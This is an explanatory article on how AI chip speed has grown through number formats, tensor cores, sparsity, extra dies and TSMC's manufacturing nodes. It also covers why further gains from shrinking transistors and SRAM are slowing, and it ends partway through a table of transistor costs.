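# How far custom chips and smaller transistors can still speed up AI hardware

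## What makes one AI chip faster than another?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor whose main job is the arithmetic of neural networks. The computing power behind AI has grown partly because developers bought more of these chips and partly because each new chip was faster than the last. Some forecasters expect those speed gains to end. A 2023 article in Asterisk argued that transistors could keep shrinking for less than another decade. Whether chips can keep improving after transistors stop shrinking depends on what made them fast.

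The same article breaks the compute of a training run into four factors: how long the run lasts, how many chips it uses, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the chips reach. Chip design affects the last two.

### Multiplying and adding

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. In most layers, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the chip multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. The weights form a grid, or matrix. Stacking many input lists together turns the whole layer into one matrix multiplied by another. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake describes the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a sequence of these multiplications with steps in between that take less computation. He estimates that training a frontier model takes around 10^25 multiply-and-add steps.

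Matrix multiplication suits hardware unusually well. Multiplying an N-by-P matrix by a P-by-M matrix takes about 2NPM operations, half of them multiplications and half additions, but the chip reads only NP + PM numbers. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is about 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers. Doubling the sides multiplies the operations by eight but the data by only four. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online textbook by Google engineers, attributes much of matrix multiplication's dominance in AI to this property. Most of the steps are also independent, so a designer can fill a chip with multiply-add units and run them all at once.

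A chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units times the clock rate times the operations each unit completes per clock cycle. Google's first TPU, a custom chip it began using in 2015, had a grid of 256 by 256 units running at 700 MHz, according to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, Google's own account of the chip. Each unit did one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the chip's peak speed was 65,536 × 700 million × 2, or about 92 trillion operations per second.

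The much later TPU v5e has four grids of 128 by 128, which is again 65,536 units. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* gives its peak as 197 trillion operations per second, which implies a clock of about 1.5 GHz, roughly double the earlier chip's. Comparing only clocks and unit counts understates the progress, because the newer units handle 16-bit floating-point numbers where the old ones handled 8-bit integers. On 8-bit integers, the v5e does 394 trillion operations per second.

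### Why power became the limit

More units and a faster clock both cost power. A chip uses most of its power charging and discharging tiny capacitances as its transistors switch, and Atienza, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management*, give the standard formula:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the fraction of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle. Even the data affects it. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse changed only the values in the matrices, not their size, and the GPU's power draw changed notably.

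Voltage has the largest effect on switching power, because that power is proportional to the square of the voltage. A chip that uses 400 watts for switching at 1 volt and 2 GHz would use 100 watts at half a volt and the same clock speed. But transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage. If the clock speed also had to halve, the chip would use 50 watts, an eighth of the original power for half the speed, so each operation would take a quarter of the energy. Two such chips working in parallel would match the original's speed at 100 watts, but the buyer would pay for twice the silicon, and splitting up the work and collecting the results would use some energy. Real chips also save less than this near their normal operating point, where voltage falls by a smaller proportion than clock speed.

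For decades manufacturers got the lower voltage almost as a by-product of making transistors smaller. People often confuse two regularities from that period. The first, Moore's law, concerns the number of transistors. Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the count per chip would double every year or two. His original version concerned the count at the lowest price per transistor, which matters for computing per dollar. Growth in the count itself has since fallen behind his prediction. Intel's Xeon E5 processors went from 2.3 billion transistors in 2010 to 7.2 billion in 2016, which *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* puts at a factor of 2.5 behind Moore's pace.

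In 1974, Robert Dennard showed that if voltage shrinks in proportion to a transistor's dimensions, power per unit of chip area stays constant. This is called Dennard scaling, and it follows from the formula above. Suppose a new manufacturing generation cuts every length to 0.7 of its old value, so twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The first column of figures below shows what happens when the voltage shrinks by the same factor, and the other two show what happens when it stays the same.

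| Change per generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, clock still rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

In the first column the customer gets twice the transistors, each 40 per cent faster, for the same power.

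The industry never followed this recipe exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reviews two decades of microprocessors. Supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, because designers had gained some slack by switching to a type of circuit that used less power. It then fell roughly in line with feature size until the 130-nanometre generation, when it stalled. Designers had meanwhile raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone allowed, and power density rose about thirtyfold over the period, so by then they had little room to raise power further.

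Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold, so lowering the supply voltage means lowering the threshold too. But a small current leaks through even when the gate is below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. By the figures in Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by 160 millivolts increases the leakage a hundredfold. The rate of growth depends on temperature and doesn't improve as transistors shrink, so there is a physical limit below which cutting the voltage adds more leakage than it saves in switching. Course notes from the University of Cambridge's *Deep Submicron and Dark Silicon* say the problem appears at around 1 volt.

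From the mid-2000s, then, chip designers lived in the right-hand columns of the table. Doubling power density every generation was out of the question, so clocks levelled off, and manufacturers spent their new transistors on several processor cores per chip. That helps only with work that divides. If an eighth of a task has to run in sequence, no number of cores can speed it up more than eightfold, a rule that Gene Amdahl set out in 1967. (Matrix multiplication divides very well, which is one reason AI chips kept improving while ordinary processors slowed.)

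In the last column, power per area rises 40 per cent each generation even with the clock frozen. On a fixed power budget, only about 70 per cent of the transistors could switch at the old rate after one generation, and about a third after three. The rest is called dark silicon, which Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect who studied the problem, defined in MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013) as the fraction of a chip that has to stay off because of power limits. Atienza and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include parts that run at a reduced clock.

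The looser sense fits current AI chips better. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured large matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU with a limit of 1,000 watts. Well-written programs keep its tensor cores, the blocks that multiply small matrices in one instruction, busy for about 95 per cent of cycles. The board then hits its power limit, and the firmware lowers the clock speed and voltage until the draw fits, which slows the whole chip instead of switching parts of it off. Under these conditions the running time is roughly the energy the job needs divided by the power limit. One of the paper's programs took 0.6 per cent more clock cycles than the best version in Nvidia's library but finished about 5 per cent faster, because it moved less data around the chip and so used 5.6 per cent less energy.

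### From CPU to fixed circuit

If power is scarcer than transistors, it makes sense to use transistors for circuits that do a particular job with less energy. In *Domain-Specific Architecture I*, Alameldeen and Shriraman (2024) place hardware on a spectrum from general-purpose to specialised, and each step along it involves a trade-off.

The CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, is at the general-purpose end of the range. It runs almost any program well, including programs full of unpredictable branches. It uses much of its area and energy to predict which instruction comes next, reorder instructions and keep the data it is likely to need nearby, and relatively little for arithmetic.

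A GPU devotes much less of its hardware than a CPU does to running a single sequence of instructions quickly. It has many simpler cores and keeps thousands of threads in progress at once, so it performs well when the same operation applies to a lot of data and poorly otherwise. The same GPU can still be programmed to train a language model, render graphics or simulate a physical system.

A custom chip such as the TPU goes further, with one small control core directing four matrix grids and 2,048 other arithmetic units. JAX's *How to Scale Your Model* describes this ratio as a source of both efficiency and inflexibility, since the chip is poorly suited to work whose steps depend on the data. The grid's layout also saves energy. Reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than a multiplication, so each unit in the grid passes its numbers directly to its neighbour, and one read serves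 many multiplications. *How to Scale Your Model* also says the TPU would have been a costly mistake if neural networks had changed in a way it could not handle.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose owners can rewire the logic after manufacture, but the wiring that allows this takes up area and limits the chips' speed.

The least flexible design is a circuit wired for one task. It fetches no instructions and wastes the least energy, but it cannot do anything else. Designers can also put such circuits inside a more flexible chip, so that only part of the chip becomes useless if the task is no longer needed. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a chip with 30 per cent of its area devoted to one mathematical function. If model builders switch to a different function, that area is wasted. Architects limit this risk by adding programmable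 units next to the fixed ones, which reduces the fixed circuits' advantage.

GPUs and custom chips are less distinct than they used to be. Nvidia has put tensor cores in its GPUs since 2017, so a modern GPU is a programmable chip with a good deal of specialised matrix hardware.

### Per chip, per watt, per dollar

"Faster" can mean more operations per second per chip, per watt, or per dollar, and these measures often give different answers. For example, Google compared its first TPU with the Nvidia K80, a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. Across six neural networks in production use, one TPU die (a single piece of silicon) did 15.3 times the work of one K80 die. But a K80 card has two dies, so the TPU's lead per card is about half that. Per watt, the TPU server was 16 times better, or 29 times excluding the host computer's power. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural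 Networks* gives no per-dollar figure because Google treats its prices as confidential. It uses the per-watt result instead, because power correlates with the total cost of owning a machine. That is reasonable for Google, which builds its own chips, but it gives an outside buyer little idea of how a GPU's price would affect the comparison.

Speed per chip is the easiest of the three measures to inflate. The B200 may draw 1,000 watts and the older H100 NVL about 400, so the B200 would do 2.5 times the work even if it did no more per joule. It also contains two large dies. Buyers with enough work to spread across many chips may not care about speed per chip. JAX's chapter on running a finished model recommends whichever chip gives the most operations per dollar. At Google's cloud prices, that was usually the TPU v5e, which has less than half the peak speed of the TPU v5p.

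All of these figures can refer to peak speed or to achieved speed, and the gap between the two is often large. Asterisk put typical utilisation in training at 30 to 75 per cent. The power limit accounts for some of the shortfall, as does a poor fit between the model and the hardware. Recent TPUs have grids of 256 by 256. According to *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, in the documentation for Google's MaxText training software, matrices of half that width halve the efficiency. Deadlines can also lower achieved speed. When one of Google's services required answers within 7 milliseconds, the K80 reached only 37 per cent of the throughput it could manage without the deadline, compared with 80 per cent for the TPU.

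Arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait for data. JAX's *All About Rooflines* calculates that a TPU v5e must perform about 240 operations on every byte it fetches from memory to reach its peak speed. Much AI work performs fewer. When Google's engineers modelled their first TPU with a 50 per cent faster clock and the same memory, peak speed rose by half, but performance on their six neural networks hardly changed.

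## How fast have AI chips improved, and what produced the gains?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more peak performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Nvidia reports a much faster rise for its own GPUs of a thousandfold in ten years, or a doubling every year. Both figures are based on specification sheets, and much of the difference arises because Epoch AI and Nvidia count different things as an operation.

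### What a dollar buys

For each quarter, Epoch divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total that buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Because these are sums across 24 accelerators, each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second either way, so switching to numbers with fewer bits does not by itself raise the score.

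The correction is imperfect. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB300 at roughly 200 times the 2016 P100, which works out to 60,000 trillion bit-operations per second or slightly more. By Epoch's listed chip speeds, the GB300 reaches only 40,000 trillion at 16 bits. The higher score must come from a narrower format, in which the chip's speed rose proportionally more than the bit width fell.

Average performance per dollar across all purchases rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second to 1.4 trillion, in constant 2025 dollars. Until mid-2024 it grew only 6 per cent a year, because most buyers were buying the same chip. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for 70 per cent of the spending in Epoch's data. By the end of 2025 their share had fallen to 1 per cent, and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, had 79 per cent. Performance per dollar roughly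 doubled each year during that changeover.

Epoch's 90 per cent interval for annual growth in performance per dollar is wide, from 36 to 66 per cent. The central estimate also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year. The fitted trend is steeper because performance per dollar was flat at first, then climbed quickly, and had begun to level off by the last quarter. The data cover only twelve quarters, with one big change of chip generation in the middle, so they are a weak basis for estimating a long-run rate.

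The prices cover only the accelerator, not the server, network or electricity. For Nvidia's chips, they are what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin, while for Google's and Amazon's, they are what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. If spending moved from Nvidia to Google, average performance per dollar would therefore rise even if no chip had improved.

Peak performance can overstate or understate the gain in practice. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks of Blackwell chips running a large language model. The newer rack costs 1.2 times as much per hour and has up to 1.5 times the peak speed, so its peak speed per dollar is at most 1.25 times as high. Its measured work per dollar was up to 2.31 times as high, because the newer chips' larger memory allowed a better way of dividing the model among them.

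In November 2026, Epoch researcher Jason Li published an index of AI hardware capacity that includes memory and the links between chips. It models AI agents that keep about 262,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in memory and process about 1,000 new ones per request. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI hardware for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but they differ because newer chips are especially good at this work. On this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. When Epoch checked its predictions against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

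### Speed per chip and per watt

Epoch's other trends track chips by release date, regardless of sales, and mostly cover a decade or more. Some of the annual rates below are converted from Epoch's doubling times.

| Trend | Published | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per chip | 2023 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 2024 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Machine-learning speed per chip, since 2015 | 2026 | 60% | 1.5 years |
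| Performance per dollar, since the early 2010s | 2026 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit operations per joule | 2023 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Operations per joule, leading chips | 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| Transistors per chip | 2023 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 2023 | 19% | 4 years |

The 2023 rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 accelerators. The 16-bit figure comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024). The 2026 rows come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that Epoch updated in November.

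The biggest difference, between 36 and 60 per cent a year for speed per chip, comes mostly from number formats. The lower rate is for a fixed format, while the higher one spans formats and so includes gains from the tensor cores and smaller number formats that designers have added since 2015. In the 2023 data, a chip using its tensor cores on 16-bit numbers was on average about eight times as fast as the same chip doing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Developers could get that gain by changing number formats, whereas it would take about seven years at the 32-bit trend.

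Speed per chip has also grown faster than efficiency, because newer chips draw more power. At 32 bits, speed grew 35 per cent a year and operations per joule grew 26 per cent, so power per chip must have grown by about 7 per cent a year. Buyers also paid more for each chip. According to the 2026 overview, efficiency and performance per dollar improved at roughly the same rate, so the power drawn per dollar spent on chips stayed about flat.

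The recent efficiency rate is less certain than the table suggests. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits 40 per cent. The 2026 overview repeats the 40 per cent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29 per cent. It gives the example of Nvidia's B200, from 2024, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. That is a gain of 32 per cent a year, so a rate near 30 per cent looks more likely for recent chips.

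### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the Hot Chips conference in August 2023 that single GPUs had become 1,000 times faster in ten years at inference, which means running a trained model. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, IEEE Spectrum named this pace "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Wall Street Journal column popularized the name.

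The *Hardware for Deep Learning* slides (Dally, 2023) give each chip's peak speed. The table adds release years from Epoch's data and the manufacturing nodes that Dally named in a later lecture.

| Chip | Year | Node | What the peak counts | Trillion operations per second | Gain on the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 32-bit | 3.94 | |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 32-bit | 6.84 | 1.7× |
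| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 16-bit | 21.2 | 3.1× |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 16-bit, tensor cores | 125 | 5.9× |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 8-bit, tensor cores | 261 | 2.1× |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1,248 | 4.8× |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 4,000 | 3.2× |

Dally divided the rise into four factors: 16x from number formats, 12.5x from complex instructions, 2.5x from manufacturing and 2x from sparsity (skipping zeros). Multiplied together, they give 1,000x, close to the 1,015-fold rise between the table's first and last rows.

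**Number formats.** Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, so it did neural-network arithmetic in 32 bits. To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other. Halving the width of both numbers therefore cuts the work to a quarter, and going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it to a sixteenth. Dally's slides give energy figures consistent with this, 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one. But narrower numbers save less on addition than on multiplication, and the energy for moving a number falls only in proportion to its width. The H100's peak speed only doubles from 16 bits to 8. At that rate, going from 32 bits to 8 would give a factor of 4, so Dally's factor of 16 must include some gains that another analyst would count under a different heading.

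**Complex instructions.** Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, work out what it means and collect the numbers. Older GPUs did this for every multiply-and-add, while a tensor core's matrix instruction spreads this work over 128 operations. The V100 isolates the effect fairly well, since it used the same number width as the P100 and, by Dally's labels, the same node. Epoch lists 31 trillion operations per second for the V100's ordinary 16-bit units and about 125 trillion for its tensor cores, a fourfold gain within one chip.

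**Manufacturing.** Dally credits the move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre processes with a factor of only 2.5. He later explained that he measures this factor by performance per watt. At Epoch's rate, transistors per chip grew about elevenfold in a decade, and designers needed those transistors to build the extra multipliers. Manufacturing would therefore get much more of the credit if the measure were based on transistor counts.

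**Sparsity.** Developers can set many of a neural network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Developers set weights to zero to fit that pattern, then retrain the rest to recover lost accuracy. The chip does half the multiplications, but Nvidia's peak speed figure includes the skipped ones.

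### One chip, four speeds

How much faster the H100 is than the K20X depends on the type of arithmetic. The K20X figure includes only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for which the H100's peak is 67 trillion operations per second, about 17 times as fast. The H100's peak is about 1,000 trillion at 16 bits (about 250 times the K20X figure), 2,000 trillion at 8 bits (about 500 times), and 4,000 trillion at 8 bits when the chip skips zeros (about 1,000 times).

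A seventeenfold gain in ten years is about 33 per cent a year, close to Epoch's trends for fixed formats, so Epoch's slower rate and Nvidia's faster one describe the same hardware.

Users can still benefit from the larger multiples. A model that works well in 8 bits gains a factor of about 500 in peak speed over the K20X, because the older chip had no faster way to run it. The last doubling is more doubtful because it doesn't help unpruned models. Peak speeds also leave out gains from better software, which can matter as much as a new chip. Dally's slides report that programmers made existing A100s up to 2.5 times faster on standard training benchmarks in two and a half years.

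### From 1,000 to 5,000

Dally updated the account in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, listed for 20 May 2026 (NUS, 2026). In the transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he puts the gain from the K20X's generation to Blackwell at 5,000-fold over twelve years.

| Factor | 2023 talk (ten years) | 2026 lecture (twelve years) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
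| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Dies per package | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Dally gave no figure for instructions in the lecture, so 13 is inferred from the total. The new row reflects Blackwell's two dies, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Dally conceded that the gain was "really 2,500" because Blackwell uses two dies.

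Almost all of the fivefold improvement from the H100 to Blackwell comes from using 4-bit numbers and adding a second die, each of which doubles the speed. Manufacturing and everything else add about a quarter more. Epoch's 16-bit figures are consistent with this. The H100 does 990 trillion operations per second on one die and the B200 does 2,200 trillion on two, so each B200 die is 11 per cent faster than the H100's. For the faster GB200 version, the improvement per die is 26 per cent.

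### Which gains can happen again?

Reducing instruction overhead can bring little further gain. Dally said that fetching and decoding instructions now adds about 11 per cent to the energy of the arithmetic, so removing that overhead entirely would let a chip do at most about 11 per cent more work per joule.

Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4. Dally expects useful formats well below 4 bits, but according to Epoch's 2026 overview, there is little or no room to shrink them further. Sparsity has provided one twofold gain, and another would require models that tolerate many more zeros, in a pattern that hardware can exploit.

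Manufacturing is the only factor whose gains come with each new node, but by Dally's measure those gains are slow. A 2.5-fold gain in ten years and a 3-fold gain in twelve both work out to about 10 per cent a year. He told the Singapore audience that the returns are diminishing, as NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) also reports.

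Nvidia could raise speed per chip again by adding more dies to a package. But two dies need about twice the silicon and power of one, so adding dies does little for speed per dollar or per watt.

In 2023 Dally was confident that Huang's law would continue, but by 2026 he was more guarded. Asked whether the next decade could match the last, he said that some of the easy gains were gone but that there was room for "a bunch of doublings". He said Nvidia could still match the last decade's gain if performance doubled with every GPU generation. The A100, H100 and B200 came out about two years apart. Doubling every two years means a gain of 41 per cent a year, or 32-fold in a decade, far short of another 1,000-fold gain.

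The next generation, Vera Rubin, roughly fits the slower pace. Nvidia gives its speed as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is 2.5 times the Blackwell peak that Dally's total implies, if skipped zeros are counted the same way in both figures. On Li's index, a Vera Rubin chip has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, while a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200.

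## What does each new manufacturing node still deliver, and where does silicon stop?

A node is a generation of the process for making chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, gives its nodes names such as N5, N3, N2, A16 and A14. Node numbers once gave a length on the transistor in nanometres, but now they are only labels, and nothing on an A14 chip measures 14 ångströms (1.4 nanometres). If TSMC meets its targets, A14 in 2028 will do about 2.9 times as much work per joule as N5 did in 2020. Doubling every two years would have given almost 18 times as much.

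### What TSMC promises

TSMC describes the benefit of a new node as a choice between running a circuit faster at the same power and using less power at the same speed. A designer can't get both gains in full. TSMC gives separate density figures for logic (the circuits that compute) and SRAM (the fast memory on the processor itself).

| Node | Compared with | Volume production | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Logic density | SRAM density |
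|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 2020 | +15% | −30% | × 1.8 | |
| N3E | N5 | 2023 | +20% | −30% | × 1.6 | +6% |
| N2 | N3E | late 2025 | +15% | −30% | × 1.2 | +11% |
| N2P | N3E | late 2026 | +18% | −36% | × 1.2 | +11% |
| A16 | N2P | around the end of 2026 | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | | |
| A14 | N2P | late 2028 | +14% | −23% | × 1.23 | +28% |

Most of these figures are TSMC's own. *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*, from Tom's Hardware, gives N5's speed and power, and *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), from the same site, gives A14's figures. N5's logic density is calculated from area estimates in *Defying Moore*, Davies and Sankaralingam's article on the economics of chipmaking. The SRAM steps come from Schilling's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (2026).

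TSMC promises up to 15 per cent more speed or 30 per cent less power for A14 than for plain N2. The power saving looks smaller against N2P because N2P is already an improved N2.

Sources also differ on A16's date. TSMC planned volume production for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* lists 2027. Both may be right, because ITHome's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports that large-scale production should begin around the turn of the year, with the first chips about a year later.

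Multiplying the steps from N5 through N3E and N2P to A14, and spreading them over the roughly 8.3 years between the two starts of production, gives these rates:

| Measure | Gain from N5 to A14 | Per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per joule at equal speed | 2.9× | 14% | 5 years |
| Speed at equal power | 1.6× | 6% | 12 years |
| Logic density | 2.4× | 11% | 7 years |
| Density of a mixed chip | 1.8× | 7% | 10 years |
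| SRAM density | 1.5× | 5% | 14 years |

The mixed chip is TSMC's standard blend of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analogue circuits. Doubling every two years requires growth of 41 per cent a year, and none of these rates is close. TSMC used to come closer to that pace. It says N7 has three times the logic density of N16 and uses 55 per cent less power, and the two nodes were about three years apart. That works out to gains of 44 per cent a year in logic density and 30 per cent a year in work per joule.

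TSMC's longest-range projection implies slightly faster improvement than the recent trend. The company expects A12, due in 2029, to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, which entered production in late 2024. This is a gain of 18 per cent a year, or a doubling in just over four years. But Schilling notes that the figure applies to logic cells for high-performance chips, so it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Dally's estimate of manufacturing's contribution to Nvidia's GPUs was lower, at about 10 per cent a year.

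According to the industry site SemiWiki, TSMC told a 2024 conference that energy-efficient compute had improved more than 140-fold from its 28-nanometre node to N2, or close to a doubling every two years. Manufacturing alone can't account for that, because TSMC's stated power savings from N16 to N2 multiply to about 6.5, and the one remaining step, from 28 to 16 nanometres, did not supply another factor of twenty. The 140-fold figure probably also reflects gains from better chip design.

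### Where the gains come from now

A transistor's gate switches the current in a silicon channel on and off. When the channel is very short, the gate controls the current less well and more of it leaks. In older flat transistors, the gate covered only the top of the channel. In the 2010s, manufacturers made the channel an upright fin so that the gate could touch it on three sides. N2 is TSMC's first node with gate-all-around transistors. Their channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate wraps around each one.

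Better control helps most at low voltage. Compared with fins, N2's sheets allow clocks about 20 per cent higher and cut standby power by about 75 per cent at 0.5 volts, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node*. Designers can also match each transistor more closely to its job, because sheets can vary in width, whereas a transistor must have a whole number of fins.

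TSMC's A16 keeps the gate-all-around transistor but moves the power wires to the back of the wafer and connects them directly to the transistors. On earlier nodes, the power wires share the metal layers above the transistors with the signal wires, so current passes through a dozen or more layers and loses voltage on the way. The new layout leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage loss. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail* compares this direct contact with buried power rails and Intel's PowerVia, and finds that direct contact saves the most area.

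TSMC hasn't published the dimensions of A16's transistors. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！*, suspects that most of the improvement comes from the power wiring, since density rises by only 7 to 10 per cent and the signal layers seem to have changed little. If so, TSMC can make this gain only once per transistor design. A12 will be A14 with A16's kind of power delivery, so its advantage over A14 will come from making the same change to a newer transistor.

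Not every customer wants it, because the design takes extra work and helps mainly in large, power-hungry chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that some AI accelerators might use it but phones would not, according to UDN's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer for A16, for its Feynman GPUs.

Much of the rest comes from tuning the circuit design and the manufacturing process together. Designers build logic from a library of small ready-made circuits, or cells. With A14 they can put fast cells on the few paths that limit the clock, and cells with narrower sheets, which use less power, everywhere else. TSMC's comparison in Tom's Hardware shows how much this is worth:

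| Process and cell library | Energy efficiency | Logic density |
|---|---|---|
| N2P | baseline | baseline |
| N2P with mixed cells | +12% | 0% |
| N2U with newer mixed cells | +23% | +2% |
| A14 with newer mixed cells | +50% | +23% |
| A13 with newer mixed cells | +58% | +30% |

N2U, a late version of N2 due in 2028, has features no smaller than N2's. It is still 23 per cent better than the baseline on energy, and A14 is only 22 per cent better than N2U. So about half of A14's energy advantage over the baseline is available without smaller features.

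A13 shrinks A14's layout by only 3 per cent in each direction, which saves 6 per cent of the area. Ohara (2026) calculates in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！* that a wafer that yields 53 good dies of 20 by 30 millimetres would then yield 57.

Power density rose with every generation in the years after Dennard scaling ended. It has now stopped rising, at least on paper, because shrinks have become smaller and power savings larger. A14 fits 23 per cent more logic into each square millimetre than N2P, and the same logic uses 23 per cent less power at the same speed, so power per area falls by about 5 per cent.

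### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. The strengths of the transistors have to be balanced so that a read doesn't disturb the stored bit but a write can change it. Very small transistors differ from one another at random, and a large chip has so many cells that even rare failures matter. Logic designers could also save space by using fewer fins per transistor, but the transistors in the densest SRAM cells already had only one fin each.

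The SRAM cell has taken up about 0.021 square micrometres on N5, N3 and N2, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026). A block of SRAM also contains circuits that select and read the cells, so density could still rise by 6 and then 11 per cent, as the table above shows. A square millimetre filled only with these cells would hold about 48 million bits. N5 reached about 32 million, so the other circuits took up a third of the area. N2 reaches about 38 million, according to TSMC, which leaves a fifth for them. TSMC had therefore been reducing this overhead, and each reduction left less to remove.

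ITHome's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026) reports that A14 shrinks the SRAM cell by about 19 per cent, to below 0.017 square micrometres, in a paper that TSMC will present in December 2026. Density rises to about 48 million bits per square millimetre. Gate-all-around transistors probably helped, since they vary less from one to the next. On N2, this lower variation already reduced the minimum voltage of one type of SRAM cell by about 20 millivolts.

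Even so, SRAM density will have grown only 1.5-fold between 2020 and 2028, while logic density will have grown 2.4-fold. Independent projections at SemiWiki show gains slowing for both, more so for SRAM, and logic now packs transistors about as tightly as SRAM.

N3E makes logic 1.6 times as dense. If SRAM and analogue circuits had stayed the same size, TSMC's mixed chip would have become only 1.23 times as dense, but TSMC states 1.3. At A14, SRAM shrinks again. Density gains of 1.23 times for logic and 1.28 times for SRAM would make the mixed chip 1.19 times as dense even if the analogue part didn't shrink, and TSMC states 1.2. The mixed chip therefore gains almost as much density at A14 as its logic does. How much a language model benefits depends on what limits it, which the next section covers.

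### What a transistor costs

Moore's original prediction concerned the cheapest transistor, and the cost trend is worse than the density trend. Davies and Sankaralingam estimate each node relative to 12 nanometres:

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
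| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

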